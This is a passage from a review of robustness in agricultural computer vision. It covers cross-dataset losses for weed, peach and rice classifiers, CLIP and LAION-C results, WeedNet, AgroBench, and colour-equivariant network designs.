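Farm datasets have the same fault. An audit of 117,546 plant-health images in *CropCop* (2026) found 3,233 duplicate relationships between images that earlier splits had put in different sets. Removing copies isn't always enough, because photographs from one session can share light, weather and plants without being duplicates. *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026) describes a dataset whose published split put parts of the same sensor-recording series in both training and test data. On that split, predictions from the timestamp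 alone matched the score reported for a model that combined several kinds of input.

Sevinç, Yıldırım and Ağırman (2026) took more care in *TomatoweedDet*, removing consecutive and very similar frames from their photographs of Turkish tomato fields and trying to keep similar images of one area together. Their best detector reached an mAP of 0.938, averaged over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. The photographs come from three provinces, so training on two and testing on the third would show whether the detector is as accurate in a new province.

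### Weed detectors on seven datasets

In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture*, Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one weed dataset and tested them on another, using seven public datasets in all. They used YOLO26s, the small version of a recent family of fast detectors, and measured accuracy with the same averaged form of mAP.

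The seven datasets have different class lists. One names 12 weed species found in cotton, another covers a single species, and others distinguish only crop from weed. To make them comparable, the researchers relabelled every weed as "weed" and dropped the crop labels. The crops stayed in the pictures, so marking a maize plant as a weed still counted as a false alarm. The researchers trained one detector on each dataset and tested it on all seven, which gave seven results on the dataset the detector was trained on and 42 on datasets it was not.

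The mean mAP was 0.603 on the training dataset and 0.148 on other datasets, a loss of about three-quarters. The two best transfers were both to the PalmerAmaranth dataset, with scores of 0.562 from MultiWeedSpecies and 0.551 from CottonWeedDet12. Palmer amaranth is the only weed labelled in the test set, and both training sets include it. The mean for the other 40 pairs is about 0.13.

Results also depended on the direction of transfer. Zdraveska and colleagues attribute this to differences in species, background and labelling, among other things. One cause is the difference in class lists. The 12 cotton weeds used to train one detector include Palmer amaranth, but a detector trained only on Palmer amaranth was never trained to detect the other 11 species. The benchmark counts each of those weeds it leaves undetected as a miss, even though this is consistent with its training labels.

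Datasets also differ in the number of plants per image. CornWeed, a maize dataset, averages 79 labelled plants per image, while CottonWeedDet12 averages fewer than two. A detector trained on CottonWeedDet12 and then used on CornWeed has to find dozens of plants per image, most of them probably much smaller in the frame.

Differences in annotation rules can lower a detector's score even when it finds the right plants. Suppose two adjacent weeds each fill a 10 × 10 pixel square. One team draws a box around each weed, and another draws a single 20 × 10 box around both. A detector trained on the second team's boxes outputs the large box. When it is tested against the first team's boxes, its overlap with either one is 100/200, or 0.5. The large box therefore counts as one correct detection at the lowest required overlap and as a false alarm at every higher one, even though a sprayer aimed at it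 would hit both weeds.

Leakage between training and test images may have raised the starting figure of 0.603, because the team split five of the seven datasets at random and some of the images came from moving platforms. But leakage can't explain most of the loss. If the starting figure without leakage were 0.50, the detectors would still have lost 70% of it.

The researchers then trained one YOLO26s on the training images from all seven datasets together. Its mean score across the seven test sets was about 0.62, close to what the separate detectors achieved on their own data. On PalmerAmaranth, it scored 0.765, compared with 0.723 for the specialised detector. On ACRE, a set of robot photographs of maize and bean fields, it scored only 0.324. These results are useful to a firm whose machines work in the kinds of field covered by the datasets, but they give little evidence of how the detector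 would perform in a new kind, because the training set included images from every dataset in the test. To measure that, the researchers would have to leave one dataset out of training and then test on it.

### Peach leaves from one orchard

*Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification* describes 14 networks trained on 1,366 peach leaves from public photographs in six classes: healthy, bacterial spot, mites, chewing insects, mechanical damage such as tears, and stress from causes such as drought or nutrient shortage. The researchers then collected 180 leaves from a two-hectare commercial orchard in Murcia, Spain. They found no bacterial spot or mites there, so the local set has only four classes.

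Twelve of the 14 networks scored lower on the orchard leaves than on the public images. The mean loss was 0.211 macro F1, or 26.5%. The network with the highest public score would have been a poor choice for a grower, because its score fell from 0.849 to 0.548 in the orchard. EfficientNetB3, which ranked fifth on the public images, scored 0.806 on them and 0.811 in the orchard.

These figures are uncertain because the researchers tested on only about a fifth of the local leaves. The reported accuracies fit a test set of 37, so one leaf changes accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. It can change macro F1 by far more. Only seven of the 180 leaves had insect damage, so the test set probably contained one or two of them, yet that class makes up a quarter of the macro F1 score. EfficientNetB3 and a modified version of it both classified 30 of the 37 leaves correctly, but their macro F1 scores were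 0.81 and 0.56, and a single insect-damaged leaf could account for most of that gap.

The two missing classes are another problem, because the public score averages six classes and the orchard score four. For the network with the best public score, the effect can be calculated. Its F1 was 1.00 for bacterial spot and 0.73 for mites, which leaves an average of

(6 × 0.849 − 1.00 − 0.73) / 4 = 0.84

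for the other four classes. The change in the class list therefore explains almost none of that network's drop to 0.548. The other networks may differ.

The public score may also be inflated. The researchers cut the 1,366 leaves out of 457 photographs, about three from each, then split the leaves 80/20 by class. The paper doesn't mention keeping leaves from the same photograph on the same side of the split.

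The researchers fine-tuned the networks on the remaining local leaves, fewer than 150, and compared three methods. Training only the classification head, the part that turns a network's features into class scores, worked badly for nearly all the networks. Retraining the last layers worked best for several, including MobileNetV2, which reached a macro F1 of 0.90. Retraining every layer raised the modified EfficientNetB3's macro F1 from 0.56 to 0.93 and the number of leaves it classified correctly from 30 to 35 out of 37. Three of the 14 networks had a lower F1 after fine-tuning than before, even with their best method.

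The recovery is encouraging, but with only 35 of 37 leaves classified correctly, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 98%. This was also the best result from 42 combinations of network and method, all tested on the same leaves, so some of its lead is probably luck.

The local images may also contain a shortcut. The 73 leaves photographed in 2024 were all healthy, and every damaged leaf came from 2025. If the two years' pictures differ in sharpness or colour, a network can learn during fine-tuning that the 2024 look means "healthy". That would raise its score on test leaves from the same two years without making it more accurate in 2026. The paper is a preprint under review, and the researchers have published the local images, so others can check for this shortcut.

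### Rice diseases in three collections

Paul (2026) looked further into the causes in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, a single-author preprint that uses 5,419 images from three collections. RiceLeafBD has studio photographs on white backgrounds, while Dhan-Shomadhan and BRRI have photographs taken in fields. For every ordered pair of collections, Paul trained three kinds of network, each from three random starting points.

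Mean macro F1 was 0.719 within a collection and 0.436 across collections, a drop of 39%. On average, the transferred networks did no better than random guessing. To move a classifier from one collection to another, Paul kept only the diseases that both contain, which left two classes for four of the pairs and three for the other two. Random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two equally common classes and about 0.33 with three, which averages 0.44 over the six pairs.

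The 0.719 was measured on the collections' full class lists, a harder task than choosing between two or three diseases, so the true loss is probably larger than 39%. Here too, scores depended on which collection the networks were trained on. Those trained on BRRI's field images scored 0.60 on the studio images, while those trained on the studio images scored 0.37 on BRRI's.

Paul tested several explanations. Blacking out everything except the leaf raised the transfer score by 0.066 on average (p = 0.062), which is weak evidence that background is part of the cause. Both methods of finding the leaf used the excess green index, so they may also have removed discoloured tissue that shows the disease. Paul also replaced the networks with DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, and put a simple classifier on top. This scored 0.721 within collections and 0.451 across them, so the loss evidently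 doesn't depend on one type of network.

The proportions of the diseases also differed between collections, which caused a standard remedy, *adaptive batch normalisation*, to reduce accuracy. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract the average value of each feature. This method recalculates those averages on images from the new place. It needs no labels, but it assumes that only the look of the images has changed.

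In a made-up example, a feature is 1 for leaves with tungro, a viral disease, and 0 for healthy ones. If half the training leaves have tungro, the average is 0.5, and subtracting it gives a diseased leaf a score of +0.5 and a healthy one −0.5. If 90% of the leaves in the new field have tungro, the average there is 0.9, so a diseased leaf scores only +0.1. A little noise can then push it to the wrong side of zero, although its appearance hasn't changed. In Paul's tests, the method lowered ResNet-50's score for all six pairs, by 0.119 on average. The drop tended to be larger where the disease proportions differed more.

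*Augmentation*, training on randomly altered copies of the images, worked better. It raised the mean transfer score from 0.436 to 0.506 and improved 15 of the 18 combinations of network and pair. The new mean is still only slightly above guessing. The reason for the gain is also unclear, because the paper describes the "strong" augmentation as the same flips, rotations and colour changes that the baseline already used. Training on two collections and testing on the third did not restore performance, which is a reason to doubt that the combined weed detector would do well on an eighth dataset.

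### Apples and oranges in the sun

*Sensing-based Robustness Challenges in Agricultural Robotic Harvesting* (Beldek, Sariyildiz and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to changing only the light. The researchers laid six apples and six oranges in ten patterns on a metal grid under a camera on a tripod. They photographed the fruit indoors, in the shade of trees and in direct sun, with and without distracting objects such as leaves. To detect the fruit, they used YOLOv8, an older relative of YOLO26, without further training. The table gives the percentage of fruit detected.

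| | Indoors | Shade | Direct sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges, plain background | 100 | 86.7 | 35 |
| Oranges, with distractions | 100 | 75 | 88.3 |
| Apples, plain background | 100 | 96.7 | 78.3 |
| Apples, with distractions | 100 | 98.3 | 75 |
| **Mean** | **100** | **89.2** | **69.15** |

The mean for direct sun depends heavily on one result, the one for oranges on a plain background. Without it, the mean would be 80.5%. Oddly, the detector found far more oranges in the sun when there were distractions around them. Beldek and colleagues don't explain why. Since the oranges were the same, the exposure or the shadows that day may have mattered more than the fruit.

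These percentages also don't count false alarms. Beldek and colleagues saw the detector mark leaves as objects indoors and a shadow as an object outdoors, and neither mistake lowers the share of fruit found. In an orchard, branches hide parts of the fruit, so 69.15% is not an estimate of how much of the fruit a robot would pick.

### Which differences do these losses mix?

The next table shows what changed between the two scores in each study.

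| | Plants | Light and background | Camera | Who labelled | Mix of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zdraveska and colleagues (weeds) | Other species, crops and ages | Changed | Changed | Different teams | Changed |
| *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification* | Other trees, public varieties unknown | Changed | Changed | Same team | Changed, with two classes missing |
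| Paul (rice) | Other plants, same diseases | Changed | Changed | Different teams | Changed |
| Beldek and colleagues (fruit) | Same fruit | Changed | Same | Same team | Same |

None of these losses shows how purple leaves or caterpillar holes would affect a weeding robot. In the weed benchmark, the species changed along with everything else. In the peach and rice studies, the discoloured or damaged tissue determines the correct class. The harvesting test kept the fruit the same and changed its surroundings.

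A change in the mix of classes can produce a loss of this size without any change in appearance. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of diseased leaves and 90% of healthy ones. On a test set with 500 of each, its macro F1 is 0.90. A new orchard has 50 diseased leaves and 950 healthy ones. The classifier finds 45 of the diseased leaves, but it also labels 95 healthy ones as diseased, so the F1 for disease is

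2 × 45 / (2 × 45 + 95 + 5) = 0.47

The F1 for healthy leaves is 0.94, and macro F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.71. That loss of 0.19 is almost as large as the mean loss in the peach study, yet the classifier still recognises each kind of leaf as well as before, and its accuracy is still 90%. The peach orchard had a larger share of damaged leaves than the public images, so the different mix of healthy and damaged leaves may have made the measured loss smaller there.

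Reporting recall for each class avoids this problem, because recall doesn't depend on how common the class is. Having one team redraw the boxes in both datasets would remove differences in annotation. *Evaluating Impacts between Laboratory and Field-Collected Datasets for Plant Disease Classification* compares laboratory and field images of the same crop and disease, so the species doesn't change. The light, the camera and the condition of the leaves still differ, and a developer who wants to separate their effects has to photograph the same plants more than once.

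## Are large pretrained models still affected?

Most of the classifiers that lost accuracy on new farms were trained on a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of plant photographs. A model trained on hundreds of millions of varied images might lose much less. The best-known early example of such a model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images and published in 2021.

CLIP combines two networks, one that converts a picture into a long list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's list becomes more similar to its own caption's list and less similar to those of other captions. To classify a plant, an engineer writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a maize seedling" and "a photo of a thistle", and the program picks the caption whose list is most similar to the picture's. Researchers call this *zero-shot*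 classification because the engineer supplies no labelled pictures of the classes.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report that a small version of OpenAI's CLIP classified 63.4% of ImageNet's ordinary validation images correctly, well below ResNet-50's 76.1%. It scored 31.4% on ImageNet-A, compared with about 2% for DenseNet-121. ImageNetV2 is a fairer test because of how ImageNet-A's makers chose its pictures. CLIP scored 56.0% on ImageNetV2, while the line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 50.2% for a standard network with the same accuracy on the ordinary validation images, so CLIP's effective robustness is nearly six points.

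It was still far from immune. On ObjectNet it scored 44.1%, although that test has far fewer classes to choose from than ImageNet.

### Better features or familiar pictures?

CLIP may have learned features that work on unfamiliar images, or the test images may have resembled its training images, which came from a web full of sketches, paintings and blurred snapshots. Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect CLIP to recognize farm plants in states that people rarely photograph.

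In 2022, Fang and colleagues compared several possible causes of robustness, including the captions and the loss function, and found that the choice of training images mattered most. Also in 2022, Nguyen and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture of two collections had an effective robustness between those of models trained on each one alone. A model trained on both collections can therefore be less robust than one trained only on the better collection.

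Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for near-duplicates of test images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. ImageNet's own training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them. A CLIP model trained on the web images recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate there and 35% of those with no similar counterpart. The model may have done better on the duplicated sketches because they were familiar, but they may also have been easier to recognise if people draw the easiest subjects most often.

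A stronger test is to delete the similar images and train again. The researchers started with 200 million web images from LAION and added ImageNet's training set. For each test picture, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every web image that was even more similar. They measured similarity by comparing the lists of numbers that an existing CLIP model produces for each picture. After the deletions, the web images were no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet was. The table gives accuracy in per cent for CLIP models trained from scratch.

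| Web images deleted | ImageNet | Sketches | ImageNet-R (renditions) | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| 8.3 million similar to the sketches | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| 12.4 million similar to any of six test sets | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

A network trained only on ImageNet, with 68% accuracy on ordinary images, would be expected to recognise about 14% of the sketches. CLIP's lead over such a network was therefore about 36 points before the similar images were deleted and 31 points after, so those images explain only about 5 points of it.

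This result doesn't show that CLIP can recognise a style it has never seen. If a test picture was a sketch of a dog, the program deleted close matches from the training set but left sketches of cats and horses. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether CLIP combines sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketched dog. A farmer would want to know whether a model that has seen purple cabbages and green maize can recognise purple maize. Removing all sketches would be a better test, but it requires a program that can identify every sketch, and the researchers point out that it is unclear whether a tattoo counts as one.

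*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained models on only natural photographs, only renditions (such as paintings), or a mixture of the two. Models that began with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score on renditions. But adding a small number of renditions raised that score more than adding a much larger number of photographs. Both explanations are therefore partly right. General features help a model learn a new style from fewer examples, but they don't replace those examples. If the same holds for plants, a developer with millions of pictures of green crops may need only a modest number of pictures of purple ones.

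The deletion experiments also show how much a collection's content matters compared with its size. Adding ImageNet's 1.1 million training images to the 200 million web images raised accuracy on ImageNet by 6.5 points, but raised it on renditions by only 0.3 points and slightly lowered it on ObjectNet. The researchers could also discard three-quarters of LAION-400M without losing accuracy on the benchmarks, as long as they kept the images most similar to the tests.

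### A test for models that have seen the web

Training images collected from the web also contain blur, noise and compression damage, so ImageNet-C no longer shows how a web-trained model handles something new. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) replaces its corruptions with six that are unlikely to occur in any collection. Three jumble the picture by rebuilding it as a mosaic of other photographs, shifting strips of it sideways, or redrawing it in short vertical lines. Two cover it, one with geometric shapes and the other with small stickers cut from other images. The last divides it into a checkerboard of lighter and darker squares.

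These distortions do not imitate anything that happens in a field, unlike the generated snow and fog of Dünkel and colleagues. They are useful because a good score is unlikely to come from having seen the same distortions in training. The task has only 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and fruit, so it is easier than ImageNet's, and guessing is right about 6% of the time. Nineteen people took the test in a darkened laboratory, seeing each picture for 2.5 seconds and then clicking one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five levels of severity.

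| | All six | Jumbled pictures | Covered or unevenly lit pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 57.7 | 77.2 |
| EVA02-L | 66.8 | 63.3 | 70.2 |
| ViT-H, CLIP training | 57.3 | 55.4 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 51.1 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 19.9 | 22.5 | 17.2 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 64.0 | 46.5 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 55.1 | 38.8 |

The two EVA models are large vision transformers. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer written questions about images. Both date from 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times since, so their scores are weak evidence of what the newest models can do.

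Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform people on unfamiliar images, but their figures suggest a narrower claim. EVA-G's 12-point lead over the best person comes entirely from the covered and unevenly lit pictures, and it was six points behind on the jumbled ones. The stickers hid between 66% and 92% of the object, depending on severity, and the researchers suspect that models identified many objects from the visible background. Water helps to identify a boat, but soil doesn't help to distinguish a maize seedling from a weed growing beside it. The checkerboard result is more encouraging for farms, because the pattern somewhat resembles dappled shade. EVA-G scored 97.2% on it, and the best person scored 63.4%.

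Models and people also failed on different pictures. To measure this, the researchers used *error consistency*:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a hand weeder and a classifier each recognise 80 plants out of 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68% of the plants. If κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.25, they agree on 76%. The weeder then recognises 12 of the 20 plants that the classifier gets wrong. In LAION-C, κ between people and models ranged from roughly 0 to 0.4, so a high average score does not guarantee that a person would make the same mistakes as the model.

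Fine-tuning the ViT-H on about 336,000 images with the same distortions raised its accuracy on the vertical-line pictures from 51.2% to 93.6%. The pictures contained enough information for accurate classification, but broad pretraining had not taught the network to use it.

### Fourteen million photographs of weeds

Plant models can use the same approach with pictures closer to their task. *WeedNet* first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures and then on 14 million photographs from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers share sightings of plants and animals. In both stages it learned by filling in hidden parts of each picture, without captions or labels. It then trained on the iNaturalist photographs again, this time with the species names.

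The model identified 1,593 species with 91.02% accuracy on iNaturalist images kept out of training. Its accuracy on nine outside datasets, without fine-tuning, ranged from 25.71% to 72.33%. The best of these scores is almost 19 points lower, but the datasets differ in species and plant age, so the drop is not purely an effect of new conditions. The true loss could also be larger, because the developers added several public weed datasets to the labelled training images, and some of the nine may therefore not have been entirely new to the model.

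Fine-tuning on a few local images closed most of the gap. The lowest score, on a set of young plants called PlantSeedlingV2, rose from 25.71% to 86.25% in a ten-shot test, which by convention means ten training images per species, and to 91.25% with twenty. In the rice experiment described earlier, DINOv2 features barely improved transfer between collections, but Paul trained the final classifier on images from another collection, while WeedNet's developers used images from the collection they tested on. Using local images is realistic for a grower who can photograph a field before the robot starts work, but the WeedNet test doesn't show how accurate the model would be if the plants then turned purple.

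Across WeedNet's species, an extra 1,000 training images was associated with an accuracy gain of only 0.22 points. In many of the remaining errors, the model confused close relatives, such as different amaranths. Its accuracy was 95.78% when it only had to name the genus. The developers also found that some species come in several distinct forms, and that the model did badly on a species when the training images didn't cover that variety. For example, if a collection has mostly green maize seedlings, adding thousands more green ones won't help the model recognize purple maize.

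### Asking a multimodal model

A *multimodal model* accepts a picture and a written question. *AgroBench* (Shinoda, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such models on 4,342 multiple-choice questions about farm images. An agricultural scientist prepared the questions, most of which have five possible answers. The seven tasks are identifying diseases, pests and weeds, advising on crop and disease management, choosing or explaining machinery, and recognising traditional farming methods. In the weed task, a box marks the plant and the model chooses its species. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

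| | Weed identification | Disease identification | Disease management | Mean of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17.9 | 21.8 | 15.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.2 | 62.9 | 81.6 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 64.2 | 87.4 | 73.5 |
| QwenVLM-72B | 34.5 | 58.0 | 87.9 | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 30.1 | 45.5 | 72.6 | 51.3 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B, without the image | 19.7 | 26.1 | 70.3 | 37.5 |

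All of these models had their lowest score on weeds, the task closest to a weeding robot's. It is harder than the robot's task in that a robot may only need to tell maize from everything else, but easier in that the correct name is among the options. When Shinoda and colleagues removed the options and asked for a name, only 9% of answers even partly matched the weed's name. Strict matching may have rejected some correct synonyms, but the options evidently help a lot.

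The high scores for disease management are poor evidence of good vision. Without seeing the picture (last row), LLaVA-Next-8B still chose the right advice 70.3% of the time, only 2.3 percentage points less often than with it. Many diseases call for similar measures, such as pruning infected parts or avoiding humidity, so a model can guess the answer from general knowledge. In weed identification, by contrast, accuracy without the image fell to about chance.

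Shinoda and colleagues also gave some of the questions to 28 students with at least a bachelor's degree in agriculture, who could not search the internet. The students identified 20% of the weeds, which is no better than guessing, so a model can beat them without being good at identifying weeds. The questions cover 108 weed species, whereas someone who weeds by hand needs to know only the plants in one field.

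In a sample of GPT-4o's mistakes on all seven AgroBench tasks, Shinoda and colleagues attributed 52% to a lack of knowledge and 33% to a failure to detect the relevant detail. Missing knowledge may be easier to supply than missing photographs. A model trained on agronomists' advice could have learned that cold turns maize purple even if its training data included few examples. AgroBench's weed task doesn't test whether a model would use that information when classifying a purple seedling, because the task requires only a species name.

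### Rare plants and small computers

Large image collections may contain very few photographs of plants in unusual states. The median species in WeedNet's collection has 3,347 training images. If one photograph in a thousand showed leaves turned purple by cold, that species would have about three such images.

Growers who ask an expert for help are more likely to photograph plants that look wrong. *AgMMU* (Gauba, Pi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 116,231 such exchanges between the public and agricultural advisers in the United States from 2013 to 2024. Even in these exchanges, questions about nutrient deficiency were much scarcer than questions about disease, and the team had to select its test questions carefully to balance the topics. Cold stress may be better represented than nutrient deficiency, but a developer would need to count the examples to know.

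Field robots are also limited by their computers, which are much smaller than those that run the best models. WeedNet has 633 million weights, about 25 times as many as ResNet-50. A smaller model can score almost as well as a larger one on ordinary images and still be much less robust. Li and colleagues tested two sizes of ConvNeXt, both with CLIP training. The larger scored 88.6% on ImageNet and the smaller 87.6%, but on LAION-C they scored 54.8% and 42.3%. The two models differed in some details of their training, so size may not explain the whole gap.

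Speed depends on the hardware. WeedNet processed 2.4 images per second on an ordinary desktop processor and up to 163 on a portable AI workstation that weighs 1.2 kg. It classifies one plant at a time, so a picture with 79 plants, the average in the CornWeed dataset, would take 33 seconds on the desktop processor and half a second on the workstation. A robot moving at a walking pace of one metre per second would travel 33 metres or half a metre in that time. WeedNet's developers suggest that a tractor could carry the workstation. They expect to have to compress the model for the smaller embedded computers common on farm robots, which they leave to future work.

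## Which changes to training and sensors help?

Developers whose robot can't carry a very large model can still make its classifier more robust by altering the training images, building some tolerance of colour changes into the network, adjusting the classifier to a new field, or changing the camera and its light. Most of the gains were measured on photographs of flowers, everyday objects and healthy crops, so how far they apply to discoloured or chewed plants is partly a matter of judgement.

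### Altered training images

Augmentation is usually the cheapest remedy. It trains the classifier on altered copies of the images that keep their original labels, so the altered feature no longer reliably predicts the class. In the drought example above, the crop had a greenness of 0.9 and the weeds 0.7, so a boundary at 0.8 separated them. Suppose a program lowers the greenness of each training image by a random amount between 0 and 0.6. The crop then ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 and the weeds from 0.1 to 0.7. With equal numbers of each, no boundary on greenness alone gets more than two-thirds of the plants right, so training has to put more weight on leaf shape.

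In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) measured how colour shifts affect accuracy on Flowers-102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. A standard ResNet-18 classified 66.8% of the ordinary test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to an average of 13.4% when the researchers rotated the images' hues by varying amounts. Random colour shifts during training raised that average to 68.4% and accuracy on ordinary images to 68.8%.

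That gain is about as large as augmentation can produce, because the training and test images changed in the same way. AugMix, which helped with paintings and sculptures in the tests by Taori and colleagues, raised accuracy to 75.5% on ordinary flowers but only to 16.0% on hue-shifted ones. Training with colour shifts can also lower accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 69.2%.

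The standard technique closest to simulating chewed leaves is *random erasing*, which covers a randomly placed rectangle in each training image so that the classifier cannot depend on one part of the leaf. The rectangle imitates caterpillar damage only crudely, since it has straight sides and no soil shows through it. Adding simulated rain or fog to training images is a similar approach, and its benefit may be as narrow as that of the brightened and blurred training pictures in the tests by Taori and colleagues.

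Some augmentations use knowledge of the task. *Advancing precision agriculture* (Rogers, De La Iglesia and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to tell sprayed lettuces and weeds from dry ones, using photographs of trays of plants before and after spraying. It tested two augmentations. One subtracts the first picture from the second, which leaves mainly the spray deposits, and the other uses a threshold to concentrate on green leaves. Subtraction improved robustness by 50.83% over the baseline and thresholding by 42.26%, averaged over nine robustness tests and four networks.

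These are relative improvements on a different task, so they don't predict how many more purple seedlings a classifier would recognise. The methods also have limits in a maize field, because subtraction needs two pictures of the same scene, and a threshold that selects green leaves would discard purple ones, as the excess green index does.

### Tolerance built into the network

Instead of teaching a network to disregard a feature, a developer can design it so that the feature can't affect the answer. Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, did this with a first layer that detects edges in a way that cancels the strength of the light. In simplified form, their most successful version computes

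edge strength = change in brightness across the edge / brightness at the edge

Suppose brightness rises from 60 on the soil to 120 on a leaf. Dividing the change (60) by the average (90) gives 0.67. At dusk, with half the light, the values are 30 and 60, and the result is still 0.67 (30/45). The full version also includes changes in colour across the edge, but it combines the brightness and colour changes into a single map of edge strengths, so the later layers never receive the leaf's colour.

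The researchers trained ResNet-18 on 10,000 daytime photographs of ten kinds of object and tested it on night-time ones. The new layer raised accuracy at night from 48.3% to 59.7%, and by about one percentage point in daylight. Training already included random changes of brightness and colour, so the layer gave a benefit that this augmentation had not. Other versions of the layer cancelled more, such as shadows or the colour of the light, but none did as well. Cancelling more may also remove information that helps to identify the object.

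*Equivariance* is a less drastic design. If T is a change to the image x, and Φ(x) is the output of a layer, the two properties are

invariance: Φ(Tx) = Φ(x)

equivariance: Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x)

where T′ is a predictable change in the output. An invariant layer gives the same output for a green leaf and a red one. An equivariant layer gives the same pattern of responses but stores it in a different place, which preserves the colour for later layers to use.

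In their 2023 design, Lengyel and colleagues use each filter in three versions, 120° apart on the colour wheel. A turn of 120° moves the red, green and blue values round by one place. If a filter has learned to detect green by computing 2G − R − B, the layer automatically adds versions that compute 2B − R − G and 2R − G − B. For the green leaf pixel used earlier, (60, 120, 40), the green filter gives 140. For the purpled pixel, (110, 70, 90), it gives −60, but the red version gives 60. When a maize leaf turns purple, a network that has learned its outline in green can therefore partly reuse what it learned.

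The next table gives accuracy in per cent. The hue-shifted results are averages over shifts around the whole colour wheel. The equivariant network uses the new layers in only the first two of its four stages.

| | Flowers, ordinary | Flowers, hue-shifted | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, hue-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.8 | 13.4 | 69.7 | 54.7 |
| Colour-invariant | 68.7 | 59.0 | 65.8 | 64.6 |
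| Colour-equivariant | 68.4 | 33.3 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| Standard, with random colour shifts in training | 68.8 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| Colour-invariant, with the same shifts | 75.1 | 75.7 | 66.0 | 65.0 |
| Colour-equivariant, with the same shifts | 71.7 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 68.7 |

Training with random colour shifts alone improved accuracy on hue-shifted images more than either design did alone. Combining the colour shifts with the equivariant layers added another 3 points on flowers and 1.6 on ImageNet. Without colour shifts in training, the equivariant network's accuracy on flowers peaked at hue shifts of 0° and 120° in either direction, and fell in between. The green and purpled pixels differ in hue by 135°, which is fairly close to the 120° peak.

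Equivariance increases the computation needed to run a network. By the researchers' formula, a network with three hues and the common 3 × 3 filters needs about four times the arithmetic of an ordinary network of the same width, and a third more weights. The researchers narrowed their networks to keep the number of weights equal, which left less capacity for everything else.

The red version's response to the purpled pixel was only 60, compared with 140 for the green leaf, because the purpled leaf is also less vivid. Vividness (saturation) and brightness are harder to handle than hue because their scales have ends. If a program raises a saturation of 0.67 by 0.5, it has to cut the result off at 1, and lowering it by the same amount then gives 0.5 instead of 0.67. In *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) map each scale onto a circle, so a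 shift past the end turns back and no information is lost. On computer-rendered shapes, this reduced the average error in equivariance to saturation changes from 0.445 to less than 0.00001. When the researchers changed every hue in these scenes, a standard network misclassified 51% of the images, while the equivariant networks misclassified almost none. However, a rendered cube on a plain floor is much easier to classify than a seedling among weeds.

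### Does pretraining make special designs unnecessary?

In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) tested this for rotation, which matters for robots that photograph plants from above. They built a version of ConvNeXt that applies each filter in four orientations, a quarter-turn apart. Trained from scratch on nine image collections, this version was on average 10.26 percentage points more accurate than the standard ConvNeXt, with a sixth of the weights. Randomly rotating the standard network's training images lowered its accuracy by 7.71 points.

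The lead largely carried over to images from other sources. A network trained on one collection of pet photographs and tested on a separate collection of dog photographs led by 15.26 points. The lead was 2.25 points on tissue images from other hospitals and 1.49 points on a second collection of scenes. But the lead on ordinary pet photographs was already 15.22 points. The design usefully improved results on both kinds of image, but there is little sign that it reduced how much performance the network lost when the source changed.

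The rotation-equivariant network's lead over the standard network shrank by 9.72 points for every tenfold increase in training images, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 images. After pretraining on ImageNet, the standard network was ahead by 2.84 points on average, and by 4.45 points on ImageNetV2. Pretraining mattered a lot on the pet photographs, where the rotation-equivariant network scored 71.4% when trained from scratch and the standard network scored 95.7% after pretraining and fine-tuning.

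A developer with a few thousand plant photographs can usually start from a pretrained network, so these results favour pretraining over a special design. The results may not hold for changes in colour, because ImageNet contains objects at many angles but probably very few purple maize seedlings. A special design may also need extra engineering to run fast. The first version of the rotation-equivariant network processed 1,089 images per second, compared with 2,321 for the standard network, and Hölzl and colleagues had to reorganise its calculations to match the standard network's speed.

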